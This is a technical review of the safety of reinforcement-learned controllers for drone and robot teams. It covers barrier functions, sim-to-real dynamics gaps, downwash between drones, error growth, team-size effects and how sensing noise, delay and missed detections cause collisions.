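# Safety of learned controllers for robot teams under partly unknown dynamics and noisy perception

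## Robot teams, learned controllers and the meaning of safety

A robot team is a group of drones, ground robots or vehicles that move through the same space, often on a shared task. A learned controller steers each robot with a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into its next action. Reinforcement learning tunes this function by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Early trials involve many crashes, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator and then move it to real robots. The real robots can collide for reasons that never came up in training. They may accelerate, drift or push air at each other differently from the simulated ones, or their sensors may report positions that are a few centimetres off. Research on the safety of learned controllers examines what can be guaranteed under these conditions.

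A good running example is the team of eight simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors) that Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each drone flies towards its own goal in a room ten metres on each side. In one scenario, two groups swap goals several times and have to fly through each other. A drone's state is its position relative to its goal, its velocity, its orientation and its rate of rotation. The team's state is the states of all the drones together with their goals. A drone's observation includes only its own state and the relative positions and velocities of six neighbours. Its action is four numbers between 0 and 1, which set the thrust of each motor. All eight drones run copies of one network, and together these copies form the team policy.

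Each drone receives a reward at every time step. The reward falls by one point per second for each metre between the drone and its goal, and by five points at each new collision, with further deductions for crowding a neighbour, spinning, tilting and heavy thrust. Ignoring discounting and these further deductions, a collision lowers the total reward as much as five seconds spent one metre from the goal. Training with this kind of reward discourages collisions but does not forbid them. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey of the field, *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, that even the best possible policy for such a reward may still allow some crashes.

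In simulation, the eight drones had 0.02 collisions per drone per minute. When the same policy controlled a team of 128, the rate rose to 8.63, and another 200 million training steps at the new size brought it down to 1.37. The drones and their sensors were the same, but the larger team ran into situations that were rare or absent in training.

### The decision problem

The usual formal description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes it as

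$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma\rangle .$$

$I$ is the set of robots, $S$ the set of team states and $A_i$ the set of actions available to robot $i$. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that state $s$ changes to $s'$ when the robots take the joint action $a$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward, which the whole team shares. $O_i$ is the set of observations robot $i$ can make, and $O$ gives the probability of each joint observation. $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. "Partially observable" means that no robot can observe $s$ directly, and "decentralised" means that each robot acts on its own information.

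A robot generally does better with memory because a single observation is incomplete. Its policy is then $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$, the probability of action $a_i$ given the history $\tau_i$ of its own observations and actions. The team policy is the product of the robots' policies, and training looks for the team policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. Exact search is infeasible because, by Amato's rough count, even a robot with two actions, two observations and ten steps has $2^{1024}$ possible deterministic policies. Batra and colleagues simplified the problem by giving each drone its own reward and having the network act on the current observation alone. Amato warns that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use history. When sensing is noisy, for example, a network without memory cannot average out fluctuations in its position readings.

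Most MARL methods follow a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the algorithm may use anything the simulator holds, including the exact state and the actions of every robot. In flight, each robot has only its own observations. The standard algorithm is multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (multi-agent PPO). It trains two networks, the policy and a critic $V$, which estimates how much reward the team will still collect. After each step the algorithm computes an advantage, $A \approx r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$, positive if things went better than the critic's estimate. It then adjusts the policy to increase

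$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i\mid\tau_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i\mid\tau_i)} .$$

Training makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. Clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio $\rho_i$ more than $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which keeps one noisy batch from ruining the policy. The critic is not needed after training.

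*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) established the method with strong results on four cooperative games and test beds. Drone researchers still use it, for instance in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *CrazyMARL* (2025), a study of drones that carry a load on cables, a variant with only local critics was enough for up to three drones, so a shared critic is not always necessary.

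The scheme has a weakness when perception is noisy. Amato shows that a critic given only the true state produces biased estimates when the robots have partial information. Such a critic assigns no value to actions that only gather information, because its input already contains the true state. A drone would therefore get no credit for slowing down to locate its neighbour more accurately. This bias is a concern for the net-carrying drones, whose critic takes exact positions, velocities and orientations as input. Critics that take both the state and the history avoid the bias.

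### Two errors, and two meanings of "unknown dynamics"

Control engineers write $x$ for the team state and $u$ for the joint action. With $\hat f$ for the nominal model, the real motion and the real observation of robot $i$ at step $k$ are

$$x_{k+1} = \hat f(x_k, u_k) + d_k, \qquad y_{i,k} = O_i(x_k + e_{i,k}),$$

where $d_k$ is the model error, $e_{i,k}$ the measurement error, and $O_i$ now stands for the function that picks out the part of the state within the robot's sensor range. Two robots can hold different errors about the same neighbour. The model error also has a part peculiar to teams, the influence of robots on one another, for which Garg and colleagues reserve a separate term. Drones, for example, push air down onto whatever flies below them. Batra and colleagues did not model this downwash explicitly, though their real drones recovered from it. An error of this sort is no independent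 noise, because it grows as the policy flies the drones closer together.

A Dec-POMDP models randomness through its transition function $T$ and observation function $O$, so it can account for motor noise if the simulated motors have the same noise. Problems arise when the real $T$ and $O$ differ from those in training.

Papers use "unknown dynamics" for two largely unrelated situations. In the first, nobody has a usable formula for the motion, but the algorithm can draw as many samples from a simulator as it needs. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in this sense. In the second, the deployed robots move differently from everything in training.

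A method that does not need the equations of the dynamics may still fail to help when the dynamics at deployment differ from those in training. DGPPO, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, uses simulated flights to learn the worst safety violation that the policy will reach from each situation onward. Their proof that the result certifies safety applies to the dynamics that produced those flights. If the drones are then given a heavier battery, the learned values are for trajectories they will not fly. Conversely, a method that tolerates a bounded error around a known model $\hat f$ cannot be used without $\hat f$.

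*Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, So and colleagues, 2026) shows how much safety can fall when test conditions differ from training. The researchers used DGPPO to train drones that carry a shared load, with noise on positions and velocities during training. In simulation with five drones, the safety rate was 76.2%. Extra noise on the laser range finders lowered it to 71.4% at a standard deviation of 3 cm and to 52.6% at 4.5 cm. This noise changed the drones' sensing rather than their motion, but a change in either means that the certificate is learned under one set of conditions and tested under another. On real drones, the researchers scaled the commanded accelerations by 15, a factor they chose empirically, and three-drone teams then completed all ten test scenarios. Transfer can therefore work, but the training gives no reason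 to count on it beforehand.

### Safe sets and barrier functions

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety through a function $h$ of the state. The safe set is $\mathcal C = \{x : h(x)\ge 0\}$, and it is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in $\mathcal C$ stays in it. (Readers who go on to the papers of Zhang's and Choi's groups will find the opposite sign there, with positive values unsafe.)

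The distance between two drones minus the permitted minimum looks like the natural choice for $h$, and it usually fails. Batra's real drones reached 4 m/s and accelerations of 7 m/s². Two of them flying head-on at that speed, and braking at that rate, need about 2.3 m to stop. With one metre between them the distance is still acceptable and the crash is already unavoidable. A better choice for this head-on case subtracts the braking distance:

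$$h = D - r_s - \frac{w^2}{4a},$$

with $D$ the gap, $r_s$ the minimum distance, $a$ the braking rate of each drone and $w$ the closing speed (zero if the drones are moving apart).

A barrier function is an $h$ for which some available action always satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far inside the safe set $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at $h=0$ not at all. With $\alpha(h)=ch$ the condition gives $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-ct}$, which never reaches zero from above. In the braking example, full braking holds $\dot h$ at exactly zero, so a permitted action always exists. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the condition makes $\mathcal C$ forward invariant, provided the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary. For bounded, closed safe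 sets with that property the converse holds as well. A safety filter uses the condition as a constraint and changes the policy's action only as far as it must.

The condition also makes $h$ increase again after noise or modelling errors have carried the system outside $\mathcal C$. This helps if $r_s$ includes a margin, because the drones can then leave $\mathcal C$ without touching, but it helps little once they have collided.

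Policies act in discrete steps, and there a rule for the boundary alone is not enough: at 4 m/s and ten decisions a second, a drone moves 40 cm per step and can jump from well inside the safe set to well outside it. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, require

$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\alpha(h(x_k)), \qquad \alpha(r)<r \text{ for } r>0 .$$

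If $\alpha(r)=\alpha_0 r$ with $\alpha_0$ between 0 and 1, then $h(x_k)\ge(1-\alpha_0)^k h(x_0)$. This inequality covers only the decision instants. For the payload drones, Choi and colleagues cover the time in between by tightening the constraint in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which keeps the continuous motion safe if the real position never strays more than $\varepsilon$ from the commanded one. The proof assumes that the policy maintains the tightened constraint, and it needs a bound on the tracking error at every moment. The hardware figure they report is a mean tracking error below 5.8 cm, which does not provide that bound.

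For a whole team, $h$ can be the smallest of the pairwise values, and Ahmadi and colleagues show that the discrete condition carries over to this minimum. Finding an $h$ for which a permitted action always exists is harder. With three drones, each pair may be able to avoid a collision while all three together cannot, because evading one neighbour means hitting the other. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) calls such situations "leaky corners" and treats them as the central obstacle to scaling up pairwise guarantees.

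Both errors enter the condition directly. A controller that computes $\dot h$ from the nominal model omits the contribution of $d$, and one that evaluates $h$ at the reported state may get a value well above zero when the true value is negative.

### Kinds of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee ensures that $h(x_k)\ge 0$ at every step as long as model and measurement errors stay within stated limits, so it is only as reliable as those limits.

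A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of failure, $\Pr(h(x_k)\ge 0 \text{ for all } k\le K)\ge 1-\delta$. It matters whether the probability covers a whole run or a single step. If the steps are independent, a guarantee of 99.9% per step gives only about 55% for a one-minute run at ten steps a second.

Average-cost guarantees limit an expected sum, $\mathbb E\big[\sum_k \gamma^k C(x_k)\big]\le b$, where $C$ is a cost for unsafe states. Garg and colleagues describe this as the most popular formulation in constrained reinforcement learning, but it suits collisions poorly. With a discount of 0.99 at 100 steps a second, the values Batra and colleagues used in training, a crash five seconds ahead counts for less than 1% as much as a crash now. Zhang and colleagues point out a related problem, that the barrier condition can hold on average while some states violate it. Their training therefore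 penalises only the violations, so that slack in one state cannot offset a violation in another.

A measured safety rate is different from all of these. The 76.2% for the payload team is the share of drones that broke no constraint, including the limit on how far they may stray from the load. With five drones per run, the share of runs in which no drone broke a constraint could be anywhere from zero to 76%.

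### The field in 2023

Garg and colleagues sorted the methods into four families. They call safety filters and related devices "shielding", and "certificate learning" means training a barrier function as a neural network.

| Family | Guarantee in theory | Guarantee in practice | Needs known dynamics | Needs domain expertise | Runs without a central computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | yes | yes | yes | depends on type | depends on type |
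| Certificate learning | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Unconstrained MARL | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Constrained MARL | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The gap between theory and practice has a different cause in each family. It is hard to check that a neural barrier function meets its condition in every state. Constrained MARL proofs may assume that value functions are known exactly and optimisation problems are solved exactly, which does not happen in real training. Only shielding has a "yes" in both columns, but it requires the designer to know the dynamics. One entry is out of date, since DGPPO now learns a barrier function without equations for the dynamics.

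The column on known dynamics in the survey by Garg and colleagues records whether a method needs the exact form of the dynamics or can use black-box samples along trajectories. A "no" under "needs known dynamics" means that a method can be trained on a simulator nobody has written out as equations, but not that it tolerates robots that depart from that simulator. The table has no column for a deployment gap, and the survey's basic definition of a barrier function sets all disturbances to zero, though the survey does mention exceptions, such as a predictive filter for linear systems with bounded disturbances.

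## How a trained team policy fails when robots move differently than in training

Real robots can move very differently from simulated ones within a single step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, measured this difference on two wheeled vehicles controlled by multi-agent PPO. Under the three existing transfer methods they tested, an action that moved a simulated vehicle forward by 20 cm moved the real one by 13 to 15 cm. Turns fell short by 10 to 25%. The real vehicles therefore lagged behind the simulated ones and followed paths of a different shape.

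### Causes within one robot

A wrong mass is the simplest case. A drone hovers when its thrust equals its weight. If the real drone is 10% heavier than the simulated one, the thrust that kept the simulated drone hovering lets the real one sink with an acceleration of about 0.9 m/s². Without correction, it drops half a centimetre in the first tenth of a second and 45 cm in the first full second. The policy does react as the drone sinks, but a policy without memory commands extra thrust only while it observes an error in position or speed, so the drone settles somewhat below its goal. Control engineers remove this offset by also correcting for the sum of past errors, which requires memory.

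Weak motors and drained batteries also reduce thrust. *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems* (Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer, 2025) notes that the hardware of the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, regulates the voltage of its motors, not their speed. The hardware therefore doesn't speed up a rotor that turns too slowly. Thrust grows roughly with the square of rotor speed, so a 10% loss of speed reduces thrust by about 19%.

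The policy can compensate for a moderate loss of motor power by commanding more, but not in emergency braking, which already runs the motors at full power. For the two drones in the earlier braking example, flying head-on at 4 m/s each, weak batteries that cut the braking rate by a fifth increase the gap they need to stop from 2.3 m to 2.9 m. A barrier function that still uses the old braking rate would wrongly classify a gap of 2.5 m as safe.

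Delay also adds to stopping distance. *Swarmlet* (2026), a simulator of the airflow around drone formations, includes a measured motor lag of 65 ms for a 32 g quadrotor, the time a rotor takes to complete about 63% of a commanded change. If the training simulator omits this lag, each of the two drones flies about 25 cm further than expected before it stops, or about half a metre for the pair. A policy trained with the lag can learn to brake earlier.

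Friction is harder to put into one number because it varies with the floor, the load and the speed. Liu and colleagues did not determine how much of their missing 6 cm came from friction, motor strength or delay. For a single drone, careful engineering closes much of the gap between simulation and reality. *E2E-Fly* (2026) combines measured physical parameters, latency compensation, a noise model and domain randomisation (training on many varied simulators), and its simulated and real responses match closely.

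### Forces between robots

Tests on a single drone cannot measure the forces that drones exert on each other. Kiran and colleagues clamped two Crazyflies to force sensors, one above the other, and ran the motors at hover power from a constant 4 V supply, which ruled out battery effects. At the closest spacing, about 13 cm, the lower drone produced only 65% of its normal thrust and the upper drone produced 90%. In free flight, the lower drone would need roughly one and a half times its usual hover command to hold its height.

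Downwash reaches much further down than sideways. It became negligible about 60 cm below the upper drone and about 12 cm to the side. If a safe set is defined by distance alone, a neighbour 30 cm above counts the same as one 30 cm to the side, although only the one above disturbs the flight. The downwash also tilts the lower drone, most strongly when that drone is about 6.5 cm off-centre and the air hits the rotors on only one side. A drone that crosses beneath another therefore loses thrust and tips within a few centimetres of travel.

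Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, measured what this does to drones in flight. Two 36 g Crazyflies flew straight paths with one 30 or 40 cm above the other, in 60 runs with six versions of hand-designed feedback controllers. For the main controller, a simple physical model of the downwash reduced the average position error by 24% and the largest vertical error by 30%. A small neural network trained on 28 seconds of flight reduced the remaining errors by a further 29% and 43%, to about 5 cm and 10 cm. (Learned corrections of this kind return later as part of safety filters.)

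These percentages imply that the controller without compensation strayed by about 9 cm on average and 25 cm vertically at worst. The abstract gives a smaller overall reduction of 31%, which would put the average nearer 7 cm. A 25 cm error would take the lower drone most of the way to a third drone flying 30 cm beneath it.

In simulation, the same uncompensated controller had an average error of only 3 cm and a largest vertical error of 9 cm at a spacing of 30 cm. The simulated downwash at that spacing was about 0.57 m/s², or 6% of gravity. The simulation also assumed perfect knowledge of the drones' states, so the airflow model does not explain all of the difference between simulated and real errors. Still, a team policy trained in that simulator would have encountered much smaller deviations than the real drones showed.

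*Online Adaptation for Flying Quadrotors in Tight Formations* (2025) trains its model on flights of two drones. For larger formations, it approximates the total force on a drone as the sum of the forces from each neighbour. This makes larger formations tractable, but the accuracy depends on how closely the combined effect of the air streams matches the sum of their separate effects.

### How small errors grow

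Let $\pi$ be the team policy. The simulator predicts $\hat x_{k+1} = \hat f(\hat x_k, \pi(\hat x_k))$, while each real step also adds the model error $d_k$. Suppose $d_k$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one simulated step can stretch the distance between two states. If $e_k$ is the distance between the real and the predicted state after $k$ steps, and $e_0=0$, then

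$$e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

Each step multiplies the existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$ of new error. With $\varepsilon = 1$ cm and $L = 1.1$, the bound reaches about 1.64 m after 30 steps, or three seconds at ten decisions a second. With $L = 1$, it reaches 30 cm over the same period, and with $L = 0.9$ it never exceeds 10 cm, however long the flight. These are worst cases, which occur only if every error pushes in the most harmful direction.

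Much therefore depends on whether the policy steers the robots back. In *CrazyMARL*, a wind of 3.5 m/s raised the cable-carrying drones' error in holding a position from 6.4 to only 7.7 cm, so the wind pushed them slightly off position, but the error did not keep growing.

$L$ can be large where a small difference changes a decision. Two robots that meet head-on may pass left or right depending on a few millimetres in their positions, and a second later the positions in the two cases differ by metres. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) describes a similar effect in an older policy that took only the three nearest neighbours as input. When robots crossed a circle symmetrically, tiny numerical fluctuations changed which neighbours counted as nearest, which changed the robots' actions.

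A value of $L$ that holds near the training flights may not hold elsewhere. Training adjusts the network only on states that the simulated team visits. Once accumulated errors carry the robots beyond those states, the network still outputs actions, but training never used the reward to correct its actions there. The model error may also be larger there. For instance, a heavy drone that sinks below its teammates ends up in their downwash, loses thrust and sinks further.

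This drift may barely affect the reward. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a policy for one quadrotor in a second simulator with more detailed dynamics and a different low-level controller. Across 100 flights, the cost for tracking the desired velocity differed by only 13% between the simulators, but the positions differed by 37 cm (root mean square), and the drone intruded up to 9.7 cm into an obstacle. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training by a matching margin. If two robots both drift, the margin between them has to cover both errors.

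Liu and colleagues derive a bound that looks milder than the exponential one. If one step of the real team lands on average within $\varepsilon$ of the simulated step, the expected total rewards differ by at most

$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \le \frac{\gamma L_V}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $L_V$ limits how steeply the expected reward can change from one state to the next. The growth has not gone away, however, because it is hidden in $L_V$. The standard argument for a finite $L_V$ needs $\gamma L < 1$, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1.1$ that fails. Their reward also drops by five points at a failure, so two nearly identical states on either side of a collision can have very different values. The bound explains why accurate single steps help, but it does not limit the number of collisions.

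### Robots that rely on each other's habits

To robot $i$, the other robots are part of the environment. If their policies stay fixed, the probability that its action $a_i$ leads from team state $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s, a, s') \prod_{j\neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid \tau_j),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the others. A weak motor on one robot changes $T$, and so changes $P_i$ for every robot that meets it, even if their own hardware behaves exactly as in the simulator.

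Joint training makes the policies sensitive to changes in how the robots move, because each policy adapts to the behavior of the others (co-adaptation). Two drones may learn to pass each other with 20 cm to spare, which is enough if both turn away in time. If one responds late, they come too close to each other, even though the other drone is working properly.

The error bound can include this dependence. Suppose a robot's own error changes by a factor $a$ per step and each neighbour adds a fraction $b$ of its error. If all errors are about equally large and each robot reacts to $n$ neighbours, the growth factor is $L = a + nb$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, for example, a lone robot's error shrinks at each step, but two neighbours raise $L$ to 1 and four raise it to 1.1, the value that gave 1.64 m above. A team can therefore be unstable even if each robot is stable on its own.

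The clearest experimental case comes from drone racing, where the robots are opponents. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two 32 g drones against each other in simulation and then flew them in reality without further training. They compared the result with a policy trained alone, using the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. Neither policy collided in the simulated tests used for this comparison, but both collided in reality. The policy trained against an opponent collided less often, and its average speed was 0.43 m/s lower in reality than in simulation, compared with 0.76 m/s lower for the policy trained alone. Training with another active drone can evidently help transfer. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the opponent provides varied disturbances, but they did not test this.

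The same policy then raced a third policy, which had transferred badly to the real drones and lost to every other opponent. The better policy crashed in all three races, twice with a clear lead and once on the way into the first gate. Its opponent's poor transfer had put it into situations outside its training. Three races are a small sample, and part of the weakness was already visible in simulation, where the better policy won only 66% of its races against this opponent on the same track. The figures do not carry over directly to cooperating robots, which have no incentive to block each other, but those robots depend on each other's behaviour in the same way.

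Robots trained together also learn to rely on each other's timing. In training, they all act at the same instant, but real robots have different clocks, computing times and message delays. With the three existing transfer methods, Liu and colleagues' two vehicles finished their tasks an average of 6 to 12 steps apart, or 1.2 to 2.4 seconds at five decisions a second.

Their own method changes how the vehicles carry out an action. The policy picks from a short list of moves, such as half a step ahead, and a feedback controller on each vehicle works to produce the intended movement. A full step then measured 19.4 cm instead of 13 to 15 cm. The vehicles also wait before each move until all of them have reported ready. This removed the difference in steps but slowed the runs.

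Each method was tested in ten real runs on each of four tasks. The existing methods had 22 collisions in 120 runs, and the new one had none in 40. Some of the collisions happened in a workspace without obstacles, where the other vehicle was almost the only thing to hit. The existing methods collided only once in 30 runs at a gate wide enough for one vehicle, but they ran out of time in 17, so their low collision rate there was mostly due to vehicles never getting through.

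Zero collisions in 40 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of about 7%. The comparison does not show whether the accurate steps or the waiting prevented the collisions, because the new method always used both. Waiting requires a working radio link, and it would not work for a drone that cannot stop in mid-air.

### Larger and denser teams

Robots can collide in a larger team because they meet in unfamiliar ways, even if each one moves exactly as simulated. This happened with the eight-drone policy of Batra and colleagues in a team of 128. In a survey, Garg and colleagues cite two older studies that trained policies with collision penalties. The survey reports no collisions in small teams but collision rates above 3% with 8 robots in one study and 20 in the other, though the original papers support a narrower reading.

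The figure for 8 robots comes from Everett and colleagues, who ran 500 random simulated scenarios for each team size. They tested one policy at two stages, after training with up to four robots and after further training with up to ten.

| Robots | Area | Pairs of robots | Runs with a collision, trained with up to 4 | Runs with a collision, trained with up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 4 m | 6 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
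| 6 | 4 × 4 m | 15 | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 4 × 4 m | 28 | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6 × 6 m | 45 | 8.6% | 2.4% |

The survey's figure matches the 3.2%, which comes from a policy that had already trained with teams of this size. The figure is also a share of runs, and a run with more robots has more chances for a collision. Per pair of robots, the first policy's rate roughly doubles between four and eight robots, while the second's does not rise. These ratios are rough because the counts at four robots are very small (three and four runs), but they suggest that much of the increase comes from the number of pairs and that unfamiliar team sizes add to it.

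Density has a separate effect on collisions. The second policy collided less often with ten robots than with eight, because the ten had more than twice as much floor area as the eight. For the first policy, the extra room did not make up for the unfamiliar number of neighbours.

The figure for 20 robots comes from *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Fan and colleagues, 2017), in which robots crossed a circle 50 times for each team size. All of the robots succeeded in teams of up to 15, and 96.5% of the robots did in teams of 20. The other 3.5% of the robots either collided or were too slow, so the collision rate may have been below 3%. This policy, too, was trained with 20 robots and later with 58.

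So neither figure measures what happens beyond the training size, but both studies show that a penalty leaves some failures even in familiar conditions. Garg and colleagues note that a large enough penalty makes the best possible policy safe in theory, but that it also makes the rewards more variable, and training then often ends with a worse policy.

Recent results on team size are mixed. In *LEARN* (2025), a learned navigation system for small quadrotors, the success rate fell from 0.88 with 8 drones to 0.16 with 24, and the rate of collisions between drones rose from 0.089 to 0.281. The paper calls this rise sublinear, but the rate grew by a factor of 3.2 while the team tripled in size. Unfinished flights (0.103) and collisions between drones together account for less than half of the failures at 24 drones. The rest were presumably collisions with obstacles, which drones may well hit while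 avoiding each other.

The way a policy moves a robot also affects how well other robots can avoid it. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), one controller made its robots turn often. In a confined and crowded space, this made their paths unpredictable, and the mean rate of collisions between robots reached 34.57%.

*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026), by contrast, reports a single learned policy whose success rate in simulation stayed between 0.96 and 1.00, from 10 robots among 10 obstacles to 100 robots among 50. The same policy flew 29 g Crazyflies indoors and larger drones in woodland without GPS, with no retraining. Performance therefore need not collapse as a team grows, though at a success rate of 0.96, four attempts in a hundred still fail.

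## How sensing errors make a trained team policy unsafe

A drone that flies exactly as it did in the simulator can still hit a neighbour if its sensors report that neighbour in the wrong place. Measurement errors range from millimetres to tens of metres. For the Crazyflie, *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026) assumes 1.2 cm of positioning noise indoors, a velocity drift of 5 cm/s and a radio delay of 12 ms. Outdoors, reflections from buildings can shift a GPS position by 10 to 60 m, according to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026). Even errors of the same size can have very different effects on the policy's action.

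### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Random noise often does more damage through speed than through position. Suppose a robot locates its neighbour ten times a second, with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma_p = 5$ cm along each axis. It estimates the neighbour's velocity by subtracting one reading from the next and dividing by the interval $\Delta t = 0.1$ s. Both readings contribute an error, so the velocity error has a standard deviation of

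$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_p}{\Delta t} = \frac{\sqrt2\times 0.05}{0.1} \approx 0.71\ \text{m/s}.$$

For a small drone with a top speed of 1 m/s, that error is most of the speed range. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a neighbour approaching at 1 m/s seems to stand still or retreat in about 8% of the estimates, or nearly once a second. A policy that brakes according to closing speed will brake less at those moments. Consecutive estimates also share a reading, and an error in it raises one estimate and lowers the other. An underestimate therefore tends to follow an overestimate, and the drone jerks back and forth.

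Taking readings half a second apart cuts the noise error to 0.14 m/s. But this smoothing adds delay, because the result is an average over that half second, roughly the neighbour's velocity a quarter of a second ago. A neighbour braking at 2 m/s² has slowed by 0.5 m/s since then.

Even small noise can make a policy fail if the policy wasn't trained on it. *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* reports that, in simulations with the Crazyflie figures above, a conventional feedback controller succeeded in every run, while a learned one succeeded in 73%. The learned controller always failed at hovering because its training data had no examples of persistent noise close to the goal.

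A constant bias, by contrast, cancels when the robot subtracts two position readings to estimate velocity, but averaging readings does not remove it from the position estimate. Its effect depends on whether teammates share it. *Radio-to-Pose Information for Gauge-Drift Correction in Cooperative Localization* (2026) splits the position errors $e_i$ of $N$ robots into a common part $\bar e = \frac1N\sum_i e_i$ and a relative part $e_i - \bar e$. A common error shifts the whole formation without changing its spacing, so the robots may fly into a wall, while relative errors distort the spacing.

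With a delay $\tau$, the policy acts on an old state, $o_t = s_{t-\tau}$ in the notation of *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026). If two drones approach each other at 4 m/s each, a delay of 100 ms makes the gap look up to 80 cm wider than it is. While the robots approach each other, delay always causes this dangerous overestimate, whereas noise can also make the gap look too narrow.

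In a team, a single observation can also mix information of different ages. A robot usually knows its own state almost at once, but its information about each neighbour may arrive with a different delay. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models these delays separately. Suppose two drones fly in single file at 1 m/s, 60 cm apart. If a third drone has the front one's current position but the rear one's position from 300 ms ago, the gap looks 90 cm wide, and the third drone may try to fly through it. The paper found that standard MARL methods degraded severely under both fixed and varying delays, though it tested them on simple particle tasks and the video game StarCraft rather than on robots.

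A missed detection removes a neighbour from the observation. If $h$ is the smallest of the pairwise values, the robot computes it only over the neighbours it has detected, so the computed value can be well above zero just before a crash. A policy that takes a fixed number of nearest neighbours as input may receive a more distant one instead, so its input looks normal. *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020) shows a real case in which a vision system could not tell a drone from the clutter behind it.

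How long the neighbour stays undetected matters. If the camera missed it in 10% of frames, and each miss were independent, five misses in a row would happen in about one in 100,000 five-frame sequences. But a drone that stays in front of a confusing background may go undetected for many frames.

Occlusion, where one robot hides another, is persistent in the same way, and it becomes more common as robots crowd together. The hand-designed controller in *Bio-Inspired Compact Swarms of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles without Communication and External Localization* (2023) rules out collisions between drones as long as perception misses none of them, but crowding creates blind spots. In practice this did not destabilise the swarm, because the drones moved to positions where they hid each other less. *Bugs with Features* (2025) compared several ways of handling hidden robots in a swarm of 40 and found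 that, after tuning, all of them reached almost the same peak performance. However, it measured performance by how well the robots aligned their motion, which is little evidence about collisions.

Finally, an attacker or a test program can choose the errors, within a size limit, to do as much harm as possible. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studies errors that hide a collision course by inflating distances and making approaching drones seem to move apart. The errors are limited to 60 m per coordinate for each drone, so two drones 100 m apart can appear to be 220 m apart.

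### Robots that disagree about the same encounter

Two robots that observe each other with their own sensors make different sensing errors. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (Conroy, Bareiss et al., 2014) showed the consequences on two real quadrotors, each with a camera. The controller was a hand-made rule in which each drone computes the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids the collision and makes half of it, relying on the other drone for the rest.

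The rule assumes that the two drones' views are mirror images. When the drones approach almost head-on, a small error determines which side a drone passes on. One drone may then swerve to its left and the other to its right, which takes both towards the same side. Their relative velocity hardly changes, so they remain on a collision course. Conroy and colleagues call this a "reciprocal dance", after the way people sidestep each other in a corridor. Their drones sometimes did this but never collided, even when human pilots tried to cause a collision.

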